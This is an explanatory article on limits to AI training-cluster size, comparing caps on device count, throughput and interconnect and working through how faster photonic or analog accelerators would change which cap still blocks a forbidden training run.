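# Limits on AI cluster size: counting devices, total throughput or interconnect capacity when devices get much faster

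## What a limit on cluster size is and what it is for

A limit on AI cluster size is a rule about how much computing hardware someone may connect into one system for training AI models. An owner needs no permission below the limit, but above it must, depending on the rule, get a licence, report to a government or let inspectors in. The hardware consists mostly of accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's H100. One accelerator as sold and installed is a *device*, and a set of devices connected well enough to work on one training run is a *cluster*.

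A limit on cluster size can count devices, add up the operations they perform per second, or measure the capacity of the links between them. When nearly every device was a graphics processor (GPU) of similar speed, the choice of unit made little practical difference. Engineers are now developing devices that do part of their arithmetic with light (photonic accelerators) or with continuous physical quantities such as charge and current (analog accelerators). If one of these did the work of fifty GPUs, a limit in one unit could stop working while a limit in another still worked.

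### Why one large model takes many devices

A large AI model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training improves these numbers in small steps. At each step, the hardware runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error, and calculates the gradient, a list of which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error.

Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of two numbers in the computer's format for fractions. Training compute is the total FLOP that a run uses, and throughput is the number of FLOP that a device or cluster performs each second, written FLOP/s. Training compute is like the length of a journey and throughput is like speed. Mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion about AI rules.

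Operations also differ in precision, the number of bits that represent each number. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes more computation than multiplying 4-bit numbers, which are coarser. A throughput figure is therefore hard to interpret without the precision. An H100 performs at best 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and roughly twice as many at 8 bits. The 16-bit figure has become a unit for measuring other hardware, the H100-equivalent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines the unit this way.

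*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. One H100 running at half its rated 16-bit speed would need some 190 years for that. Frontier developers therefore use very large numbers of devices at once, in some cases more than 100,000 H100s, according to the same paper. Large models also need many devices for their memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, and a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fills 2,000 gigabytes, so storing it takes 25 devices, before counting the working data that training adds.

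Engineers can divide the job in several ways, and each sends different data over the links. In data parallelism, groups of devices hold identical copies of the model and work on different examples. After each step they exchange and average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. When the model is too big for one device, engineers split it into shards, giving each device some of the layers or a slice of every layer. The devices then pass one another activations, the intermediate results that one part of the model computes and the next part needs. In some schemes a device also fetches parameter shards from its neighbours just before using them. Large runs combine all of these methods.

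A gradient has one entry for every parameter, so for the trillion-parameter model it too fills about two terabytes. Sending it once over a home connection of one gigabit per second would take roughly four and a half hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps. A device computes nothing while it waits for data. For this reason, cluster builders spend heavily on *interconnect*, the links and switches between devices, and O'Gara and colleagues call high-bandwidth interconnection essential for training frontier systems with current techniques.

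The need for fast links comes from how people train models today, and it has been weakening. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. One such run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes. These models are small compared with frontier models, and the work Ansari draws on leaves open whether these methods can keep pace.

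### Limits on runs, on clusters and on stocks

A *run limit* applies to the compute used to train one model. The main example in force is the European Union's AI Act. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess risks and report serious incidents. Scher and colleagues propose banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards.

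A *cluster limit* restricts how much hardware works together at one time. It caps a rate, or a proxy for one, and does not directly restrict how long the hardware runs. A *stock limit* applies to all the chips a country or firm may hold, connected or not. A country could therefore respect a stock limit while putting every chip it owns into one hall, or respect a cluster limit while owning a million chips, if it kept them in small separate groups.

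Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit the capabilities of the trained system, but nobody can predict those reliably before training, so they use training compute as a proxy. A limit on cluster size is in turn a proxy for a limit on training compute, which equals the throughput a cluster sustains multiplied by the time it runs. If a rule holds throughput down, a forbidden run takes longer, until it becomes what they call "infeasibly slow".

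The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. With 8-bit numbers and devices busy half the time, 16 H100s reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the banned level of 10²⁴ in two years. Two years is long but not impossible, and the paper calls it only "somewhat impractical". The same cluster would need twenty years for a run at the EU's 10²⁵. The protection a cluster limit gives therefore depends on how far the forbidden run exceeds what the permitted hardware can compute in the time a violator is willing to spend.

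The main reason to limit cluster size, instead of simply forbidding the run, is that a cluster is easier to check. Ansari finds that none of the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom includes an independent technical means of confirming the FLOP totals that developers report. A cluster occupies a building and draws power, and an inspector can examine it before the run begins. This advantage shrinks as clusters get smaller. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They nevertheless set their limit at 16, partly on the ground that few individuals own that much hardware, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

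Stock limits are broad, which is the argument against relying on them alone. An export ban keeps chips from hospitals as well as weapons laboratories. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue that a government could pursue the aim of US chip controls more narrowly by exporting chips that can connect at high speed to only a few others. A buyer could then run existing models and train modest ones, but could not link the thousands of chips that a frontier training run uses. Such chips did not exist when they wrote.

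The idea works because running a trained model requires far less traffic in and out of the cluster than training one. Each word of an answer takes a few bytes, while the gradient for a large model takes terabytes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and an external connection fast enough for the text the model produces but too slow for gradients. They think inspectors could set this up with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing the owner's code, though they would need physical access to the hardware.

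The strongest objection to cluster limits is that a developer could get around them by splitting a training run across several clusters. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data parallelism allows this because groups of chips that look separate need to exchange only averaged gradients, and that better decentralised training would make it easier. Two clusters that are each within the limit would then work as a single cluster that exceeds it. A rule applied to each site separately cannot prevent this, so every serious proposal needs to define when two groups of chips count as connected.

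### Who has proposed cluster limits, and which are law

In the literature on governing AI through its hardware, the idea of limiting cluster size goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions. The paper describes "compute caps", under which chips communicate freely within a pre-authorised group but only slowly with anything outside it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had already asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from being combined in large numbers to train powerful models. Sastry and colleagues called compute caps a relatively blunt method, classed them among "highly speculative" mechanisms, and left the right bandwidth limit to further research.

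O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on an August 2024 workshop, add a second purpose, verification. If a developer reported truthfully what half of its devices did and left out the rest, a record of which devices shared a network during the run would reveal the omission. For cases where the risk also justifies enforcement, they describe two designs. One fixes the membership of each group of chips in advance. The other gives each chip a cryptographic identity and an adjustable cap on how many other chips it can communicate with, or on total bandwidth. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can raise the cap.

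Experts disagree about how soon any of this could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates for verification hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Ansari rates bandwidth restrictions built into the chips as speculative, but limits on cluster size imposed through infrastructure outside the chips as achievable in the near term.

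The MIRI treaty draft is the most demanding proposal and has the most ambitious purpose, which is to postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until people know how to build it safely. Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents would be allowed only in declared facilities that inspectors can enter, and governments would have 120 days to find any others and move them there. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

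Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required cloud providers to report on clusters they hosted above 10²⁰ operations per second with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The computing threshold is about 100,000 H100s, counted in 16-bit operations. The order did not cap cluster size, and the requirement lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

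In the same month, the outgoing administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up tiers of licensing for chip exports worldwide, so it affected national stocks more than clusters. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A later draft rule was based on the number of devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs would have had accelerated approval, and larger installations would have needed advance authorisation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the 1,000-chip threshold as the point where a project becomes a medium-sized cluster. The government dropped the draft in 2026, and an official said it had never got beyond an early stage.

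The rule now in force dates from 19 November 2026 and uses throughput. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence when they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which weights operations per second by bit length, or about 758 H100s. It applies to a single data centre or several linked ones that operate as a whole. BIS (2026) says the aim is to prevent firms from getting around the controls on physical shipments by renting the same chips remotely in a third country. The rule therefore limits how much compute certain customers may use, while the data centre's owner can build as large as it likes for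 everybody else. The rule is interim, with comments open until 19 January 2027, and also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Three units and the hardware behind them

The rules and proposals above use all three units, sometimes two at once, and each unit depends on an assumption about hardware. A *device cap* assumes that one device does about as much work as another. A *throughput cap* assumes that an operation per second is worth about the same on any device. An *interconnect cap* assumes that a large run has to move a lot of data between devices.

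All three assumptions hold well enough for H100s, and converting between the units takes only multiplication. Sixteen H100s count as 16 devices, have a combined throughput of 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and are joined by a network with 16 endpoints. A drafter could write the limit in whichever unit was easiest to inspect and expect much the same result.

If a photonic device had fifty times the throughput of an H100, sixteen of them would still satisfy a cap of 16 devices. But they would amount to 800 H100-equivalents, more than the new American threshold, and would finish the two-year run in about two weeks. A throughput cap would catch them, provided the authorities agreed on how to rate them. Rating them is difficult because these devices typically do only part of the arithmetic with light, often at low precision, so the headline number of operations may overstate what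 a training run gets from them. An interconnect cap could become easier or harder to meet. Fewer devices need fewer links, and data that used to cross cables stays inside one package, which lowers the total. But a faster device finishes its share of each step sooner and may need faster links to keep it busy.

Scher and colleagues chose throughput as their main unit because they consider the speed of operations the most relevant property of a chip, and they added a ceiling on memory to make distributed training harder. They do not discuss photonic hardware, and their definitions would fit it awkwardly. The draft treats AI chips as a subset of circuits made on processes of 28 nanometres or finer, but photonic circuits are often made on older, coarser processes. Read literally, the definition might exclude some of them, although their notes make clear that they want computing capacity, not the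 type of chip, to determine what is covered. Ansari's survey excludes optical computing, along with neuromorphic and quantum hardware, and Ansari notes that researchers have done little work on what optical machines would mean for governance.

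## Working out how large a cluster the limit should allow

A drafter who wants to size a cluster limit starts from the training run that the limit should prevent, and works back to the hardware that run would need. The calculation fits on one line:

devices needed = training compute ÷ (throughput per device × utilisation × time allowed)

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues calculate the compute used in a training run by multiplying the training time by the number of processors, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed a real run achieves. Researchers more often use this formula to estimate how much compute went into a model whose developer published no figure than to work out how large a cluster a run needs. *Estimation*, the manual for the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, gives an example. OpenAI trained its image model ImageGPT for roughly 2,500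 V100-days. A V100 is an older Nvidia GPU that performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a V100-day is one day's work by one V100. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the training run used 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

### Who chooses each number

The training compute figure is a policy choice, since the drafter decides which runs are dangerous enough to prevent. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or a piece of one), so a developer with 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model of two trillion parameters on about eight trillion tokens.

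The manufacturer's data sheet gives throughput per device, but its figures can be too high for ordinary training. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit precision and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit, exactly twice the figures in the MIRI draft. The higher numbers apply when half the values in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip, which is not the case in ordinary training. A drafter who used them in the formula would get half as many devices as a run needs.

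Utilisation depends on the developer's engineering, so the drafter has to guess it. Devices wait for data from memory and from one another, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50%. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, used 60% for a cost estimate and called this figure "anecdata". He then multiplied the result by 1.5 to cover bugs and cluster failures, which is equivalent to assuming 40%.

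The time allowed is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how long a developer would wait, and that developer may not exist yet. A company racing its competitors wants its model within months, but a government running a secret project might accept several years.

A developer planning a run would put expected values into the formula, but someone writing a limit has reason to assume the violator's best case of high utilisation, low precision and a long wait. Each of these assumptions makes the permitted cluster smaller.

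### How MIRI arrived at 16 H100s

For a cluster of 16 H100s, the formula gives the same two run times as the MIRI treaty draft. An H100 performs about 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 50% utilisation it sustains 989 trillion, so 16 of them sustain 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At that rate, a run at the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP takes 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and a run at the ban threshold, which is a hundred times higher, takes two years.

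Scher and colleagues call these settings "realistic but optimistic". With 16-bit numbers both times would double, to about two weeks and four years. Training in 8 bits does not help a violator stay under the threshold, because the draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP.

The arithmetic is one of several reasons Scher and colleagues give for setting the limit at 16 H100s. They judge that the training people could do on 16 H100s in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk, since models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. That judgement depends on the treaty's ban on research into better training methods. The limit would also not affect ordinary users. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, and rates a single H100 as three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware. Scher and colleagues did not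 set the limit lower, mainly because smaller clusters are harder to find, though they say it might have to be lowered to 8.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that even a 16-H100 cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It suggests that somebody might still notice a forbidden run, because two years of continuous training would be unprecedented.

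The draft also prohibits post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and it counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. Sixteen H100s can reach that level in 73 days, so the limit protects the ban on large new models much more than the ban on substantially upgrading old ones.

Other proposals do not state a time, but dividing their limit on FLOP by their limit on FLOP/s gives one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds in eight proposals for international AI agreements. One, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, prohibits runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and processing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, equal to about 10,000 H100s. At full rated speed, hardware at that limit would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach the FLOP limit. The proposal's licensing thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, imply the same time. Dividing the limits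 in Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, would give only 116 days, but this is not a training time because the speed limit applies to a trained model producing output, not to the cluster that trains it.

### The argument that 16 is too low

One reader of the MIRI proposal objected online that its limit of 16 H100s was stricter than necessary. The largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s 1,981 years at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader thought smaller ones could be allowed. The reader suggested a limit of about 64 H100s, which would need about 50 years to match a frontier model if algorithms became ten times more efficient. Another participant added that a frontier run would not fit in the memory of 16 H100s.

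MIRI's team replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of training compute, 10²⁴ FLOP versus 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also thought 8-bit precision was the better assumption, because developers have begun to train that way. That correction alone halves the reader's answer, from 64 H100s to 32. If the limit is meant to prevent training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, 64 H100s are far too many, because they would reach that total in six months.

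The two sides also differ over how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and MIRI thinks the recent pace is faster. At threefold a year, the reader's tenfold allowance would last about two years, and the five-hundredfold gap between the two thresholds would close in less than six. A 50-year margin therefore requires a research ban that holds almost perfectly for decades.

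MIRI's own limit has the same weakness. If the trend continued, keeping the same protection would mean lowering it from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. The team does not claim to know that 10²⁴ FLOP is the right place to stop. It calls the choice a gamble, and compares it to a driver braking in fog because they know there is a cliff ahead.

Larger clusters are easier to detect, which favours a higher limit. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In the one open study behind their estimate, a classifier run on satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four of the smaller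 ones. Sixteen H100s, in two standard servers, draw about 20 kilowatts. MIRI chose a limit that makes the forbidden run slow instead of a higher one that outsiders could check from a distance.

### The same run on faster devices

As a larger example of what happens when devices improve, suppose a rule should prevent anyone from completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and that about 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027 if the trend at the time had continued.

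If an H100 runs at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it sustains 396 trillion FLOP/s and completes 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so a 10²⁶ FLOP run of that length needs about 29,300 of them. With everything else the same, the run would need 2,930 devices that were ten times as fast, or 293 that were a hundred times as fast. The arithmetic is the same whatever makes the devices faster, though photonic or analog devices may not gain that much speed on real training.

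| Device speed (H100 = 1) | Devices needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | Total port capacity at 400 Gbit/s per device | Time 10,000 devices need for 10²⁶ FLOP | Work 10,000 devices do in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,300 | 11,700 Tbit/s | 293 days | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10 | 2,930 | 1,170 Tbit/s | 29 days | 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100 | 293 | 117 Tbit/s | 2.9 days | 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The last two columns show what a cap of 10,000 devices would permit. While every device is an H100, the cap works, because a cluster at the limit has about a third of the hardware needed to finish the forbidden run in 100 days and would take nearly ten months. With devices ten times as fast, the largest legal cluster would finish the run in a month. With devices a hundred times as fast, it could in principle complete 34 such runs in 100 days.

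Devices have been getting faster without optical computing. Epoch AI found that the throughput of devices used to train large models has grown about 1.41-fold a year since 2018. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes nearly seven years and a hundredfold gain more than thirteen. A successful new kind of accelerator could bring the same gains within one product generation, leaving regulators much less time to respond.

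Faster devices could also make the site harder to spot. The 29,300 H100s would draw about 29 megawatts, enough for satellites to find the site easily. If each of the 293 faster devices drew as much power as an H100, the cluster would draw about 0.3 megawatts, less than the sites that resemble a supermarket. A photonic device might draw more or less power than an H100, but satellites and power records detect heat and electricity use, regardless of how many operations the cluster performs.

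### Counting the links

The table assumes that each device has one 400-gigabit-per-second network port, so total port capacity falls in proportion to the number of devices. The simplest form of data parallelism, in which each device holds a full copy of the model, shows why traffic falls too.

Devices usually average their gradients by a method called all-reduce. They pass partial sums to one another until every entry has a total, then pass the totals back round. Each device sends about twice the size of the gradient, however many devices take part. For a model of four billion parameters at two bytes each, the gradient is 8 gigabytes and each device sends about 16 gigabytes per step. With 29,300 devices, the total is about 470 terabytes per step. It falls to 4.7 terabytes with 293 devices, because there are a hundred times fewer gradients to average, and to zero with a single device fast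 enough to do the whole run alone.

Each port needs no more bandwidth than before. If the batch size stays the same, each of the 293 devices handles a hundred times as many examples at a hundred times the speed, so a step takes just as long. Each device still has to send 16 gigabytes in that time.

This stops being true if the builder uses the extra speed to finish sooner. To complete the run in 2.9 days, ten thousand devices, each a hundred times as fast as an H100, would have to take 34 times as many steps per second as the 100-day cluster. If the ports were already busy all the time, they would need 34 times the capacity. The shorter times in the table therefore assume that the links keep up. A smaller batch also increases communication, because the same number of examples then takes more steps, each with its own exchange of gradients.

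The assumption that a full copy of the model fits on one device is harder to justify. Training stores gradients and running averages for each parameter as well as the parameter itself. A common set-up takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so an H100 with 80 gigabytes has room for about five billion parameters. Nobody would use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that small. The two-trillion-parameter model mentioned above would need 32 terabytes.

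A cluster of 29,300 H100s has about 2,340 terabytes of memory, enough for some 70 copies of that model. If the devices became a hundred times as fast but kept 80 gigabytes each, 293 of them would have 23 terabytes, too little for a single copy. The cluster would be fast enough but could not run the job unless its owner added devices for their memory or moved data in and out of slower storage. The number of devices required is the larger of the number the formula gives for speed and the number needed for memory.

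Memory also affects how much traffic there is. When a model is split over several devices, the activations for every token cross each boundary between the pieces, once on the way forward and once on the way back. The total traffic depends on how many tokens the cluster processes per second and on the number of pieces. Both are the same for 29,300 H100s as for 2,930 devices with ten times the speed and the same memory, so each of the faster devices carries ten times as much traffic. If memory grew along with speed, the model would need fewer pieces and this traffic would fall too. Inside a server, H100s exchange such data over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, which the company rates at 900 gigabytes per second, 18 times the capacity of the 400-gigabit port. A device with ten times the speed and the same memory could need ten times that. The port capacities in the table are therefore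 a low estimate for any model too large for one device.

### How much the assumptions matter

Changing the time allowed or the utilisation can affect the result as much as a new generation of hardware. The next table gives the number of H100s needed for the same 10²⁶ FLOP at 16-bit precision.

| Time allowed | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 130,000 | 97,500 | 78,000 |
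| 100 days | 39,000 | 29,300 | 23,400 |
| 1 year | 10,700 | 8,000 | 6,400 |

The answers differ by a factor of twenty for the same hardware. Utilisation changes the number by less than a factor of two across the range that Epoch AI considers typical. Training time matters more because it has no natural upper limit. A cap just under 29,300 H100s blocks the 100-day run, but a developer willing to wait a year needs only 8,000. Over the two years that MIRI assumes for its own threshold, 4,000 would be enough. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest models grew about 1.5-fold a year, so a rule sized for 100 days could soon be out of date even if chips got no faster.

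Utilisation matters more for new hardware than the table suggests. If a device were advertised as a hundred times as fast as an H100, but spent most of its time waiting for memory and ran at 4% of its rated speed, it would do the work of ten H100s running at 40%.

Once the drafter has chosen the training compute and the time, the throughput the cluster needs does not depend on device speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days requires a sustained 1.16 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, whether the cluster contains 29,300 devices or 293. As devices get faster, the cluster needs proportionally fewer of them, and the capacity of the links falls too, to the extent that memory keeps pace with speed. A limit on sustained throughput would therefore still block the same run, but it would allow fewer and fewer devices. Aguirre lists this as a drawback of compute limits, because as hardware gets faster they would apply to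 ever smaller clusters and eventually to individual GPUs.

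## Judging how much faster a photonic or analog device really is

The calculations so far took a device's speed as given, but speed is the hardest number to establish for a photonic or analog accelerator. The advertised figure usually assumes low precision and data that is always ready. A training run needs accurate arithmetic, fast memory and frequent changes to the weights, the numbers the chip multiplies its inputs by.

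### Multiplying with light or with current

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying a list of inputs by a table of weights. For each output, the hardware multiplies every input by its own weight and adds up the products. One multiplication with its addition is a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), which counts as two FLOP.

A photonic accelerator can represent a number as the strength of a light beam. Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* describes the first steps in the company's PACE accelerator. The chip reads the inputs from its own memory, and digital-to-analog converters turn them into analog values. Each value sets a modulator, which controls how much light gets through. The light then passes through a second modulator, whose setting represents the weight. If a beam at 50% strength meets a modulator that lets 80% through, it comes out at 40%, so the chip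 has multiplied 0.5 by 0.8. Beams from many such modulators fall on one detector, which adds them because its current depends on the total light. Electronics then turn the current back into a digital number.

Weights are often negative, but brightness cannot directly represent a negative number. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, a review by Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), explains that designs based on brightness have to split signed numbers into positive and negative parts, which can turn one multiplication into four. Other designs avoid this by using interference, in which light waves strengthen or cancel each other.

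Analog in-memory computing does the same with electricity. A memory cell stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. The chip applies the input as a voltage, and the current through the cell equals voltage times conductance. The cells in a column share a wire, where their currents add up. Other versions store the weight in a capacitor and add up charge. Keeping the weights where the arithmetic happens saves the energy of fetching them, but these chips need converters at the edges, as photonic ones do.

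### Why speed per device could rise so steeply

An array with 64 inputs and 64 outputs performs 4,096 MACs each time it takes in a new set of inputs. An array with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs performs about a million, so it does 256 times as many MACs with 16 times as many inputs and outputs.

Throughput also scales with clock rate. Electrical wires must charge and discharge, which limits practical signalling in chips to a few gigahertz. Zhu and colleagues point out that optical waveguides do not have this delay, and that one waveguide can carry several numbers at once on different wavelengths. A 64 by 64 array at 1 gigahertz does about 4 trillion MACs per second. A 1,024 by 1,024 array at 56 gigahertz would do about 59,000 trillion, over 14,000 times as many.

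The multiplication leaves out the difficulty of getting light to every part of such an array. In *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators*, Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir (2026) calculate that splitting a beam among 16 units loses 12 decibels, leaving each unit about a sixteenth of the light. A chip without amplifiers can tolerate a total loss of about 15 to 20 decibels. They conclude that practical units should be only 4 by 4, joined in large numbers. Other teams have built much larger arrays with other layouts, so 4 by 4 is not a general limit, but increasing size, speed or precision leaves less light for the other two.

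*Green Light* (Bhatta and Thakkar, 2026) gives an example of that competition in a simulated accelerator with 128 wavelengths. At 4-bit precision and 1 gigahertz, the best layout could feed 93 output channels from one light source. When the detectors only had to distinguish light from dark, the same layout could feed 472 channels at 30 gigahertz. But each 8-bit number then required 256 pulses in sequence, which cancelled most of the gain.

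### Precision and noise

The first question about an advertised figure is how many bits it refers to and how many of them the hardware gets right. A digital chip still reads a slightly weak 1 as a 1, but in an analog chip a small disturbance carries through to the result. López-March, Macho-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Noise in analog programmable-photonic computation*, identify the main sources of noise as fluctuations in the laser, the random arrival of individual photons, and heat in the detector electronics.

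Running faster tends to make this worse, since each signal has less time to settle. *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026) reports a small test on the Iris data set, a classic exercise in sorting flowers into three species. The chip was right 93.3% of the time at up to 30 billion symbols per second on each channel, and 83.3% at 60 billion.

Reported precision varies by component. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a review of photonic devices, lists weights accurate to 4 bits in one material, 7 and 9 bits in two experiments with ring-shaped modulators, and 11.6 bits in a single laser-based device. A whole array is usually less accurate than its best component.

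Precision matters more in training than in inference, the running of a finished model. A training step changes most weights by a tiny fraction of their value. A 6-bit weight can take only 64 values, so most changes are too small to move it from one value to the next. To avoid losing these changes, developers keep an accurate digital copy of the weights and use coarser numbers only for the multiplications. Some now train in 8 bits this way. If a device is accurate only to 4 or 6 bits, its maker should have to show a model trained on the device before a regulator counts its full speed.

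Low-precision hardware can also do higher-precision work in pieces. Bhatta and Thakkar get 8-bit results from 4-bit converters by splitting each number into two halves. When both factors are split, one 8-bit multiplication takes four 4-bit multiplications, so speed falls to a quarter. A 16-bit multiplication takes sixteen. Drafters can use these ratios to roughly convert a 4-bit speed to higher precision, but the result is optimistic because the array must also add the pieces accurately.

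### Converters

Data enters the optical part of the chip through digital-to-analog converters and leaves through analog-to-digital ones. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, a converter's power is proportional to its speed and doubles with every additional bit. Going from 4 to 8 bits therefore multiplies the power by 16, and going from 8 to 16 bits multiplies it by another 256.

Suppose a 1,024 by 1,024 array runs at 56 gigahertz and its 2,048 converters each use 20 femtojoules per signal level per conversion. The converters would draw about 37 watts at 4 bits, which is easy to supply. They would draw about 590 watts at 8 bits, as much as many accelerators each draw in total, and about 150 kilowatts at 16 bits. The 20 femtojoules are an assumption, but even converters that used a tenth as much energy would draw about 15 kilowatts at 16 bits.

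Zhu and colleagues simulated three kinds of photonic accelerator, including their converters, lasers and memory. Conversion and modulation used more energy than the lasers or the movement of data. Larger arrays helped because each conversion then served more multiplications. The best design, which changes all its inputs quickly, was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200 GPU and competitive with the older A100 overall. The surrounding electronics removed much of the other two designs' advantage.

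These results are about energy, but the effect of a device cap depends on speed. A chip that uses half the energy at the same speed does not change how many devices a training run needs, though its designers might use the energy saving to fit more arithmetic into one package.

### Memory

An accelerator can multiply only the numbers that reach it. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from its main memory, so to run at its full 16-bit speed, it has to perform nearly 600 operations for each number it fetches. It does this by keeping numbers in small, fast memory on the chip and reusing them. A much faster device with only slightly faster memory has to reuse each number far more often, or spend part of its time idle, waiting for data.

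The American start-up Neurophos claims that the Tulkas T100, a chip it is developing, will reach 470 petaFLOPS at 4 bits, or 470,000 trillion operations per second. Peddie reports a planned memory speed of 20 terabytes per second in *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power*. To reach the claimed speed with data from main memory, the chip would have to use each 4-bit number almost 12,000 times, about twenty times as often as an H100. One 1,024-wide array at 56 gigahertz would take in 29 terabytes of inputs per second, more than the main memory could supply even if nothing were written back. The T100 therefore depends on data already being in its on-chip memory.

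Reuse on this scale is easier when a model processes a long prompt, because thousands of words pass through the same weights. Training also runs many examples through the same weights, but it has to store the activations and read them back to calculate the gradients.

Smaller photonic devices have a simpler version of the problem. The German company Q.ANT (2026) sells its processor as a card that plugs into a server over a connection carrying about 16 gigabytes per second, roughly 200 times slower than an H100's memory. Lightmatter, an American photonics company, wrote in *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) that memory that can keep growing with demand remains an unsolved problem with no clear practical solutions.

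The layout of the hardware also affects idle time. Jahannia and colleagues simulated grids of small photonic units running four image and game-playing networks, and found that square grids had up to six times the utilisation of long, thin ones. Because the lasers stay on while a unit waits, a photonic accelerator at 50% utilisation uses about twice as much energy for the same job as at full utilisation, whereas an idle electronic circuit can save power.

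### The work that is not matrix multiplication

Photonic devices are good at multiplying and adding, but Bhatta and Thakkar list steps in a language model that need digital circuits, including softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and the normalisation of each layer's values. These steps limit the overall gain, however fast the optical part becomes.

If matrix multiplication takes 95% of the time when an H100 trains a model, and a photonic device does that part 50 times as fast while the other 5% takes as long as before, the whole job takes 6.9% of the original time. The device is then about 14 times as fast overall, and it could never be more than 20 times as fast, however quickly it multiplied matrices. If matrix multiplication takes 99% of the time, the same device is 34 times as fast. A maker can speed up the remaining work by adding faster digital circuits, but these use space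 and power that the optical part was supposed to save.

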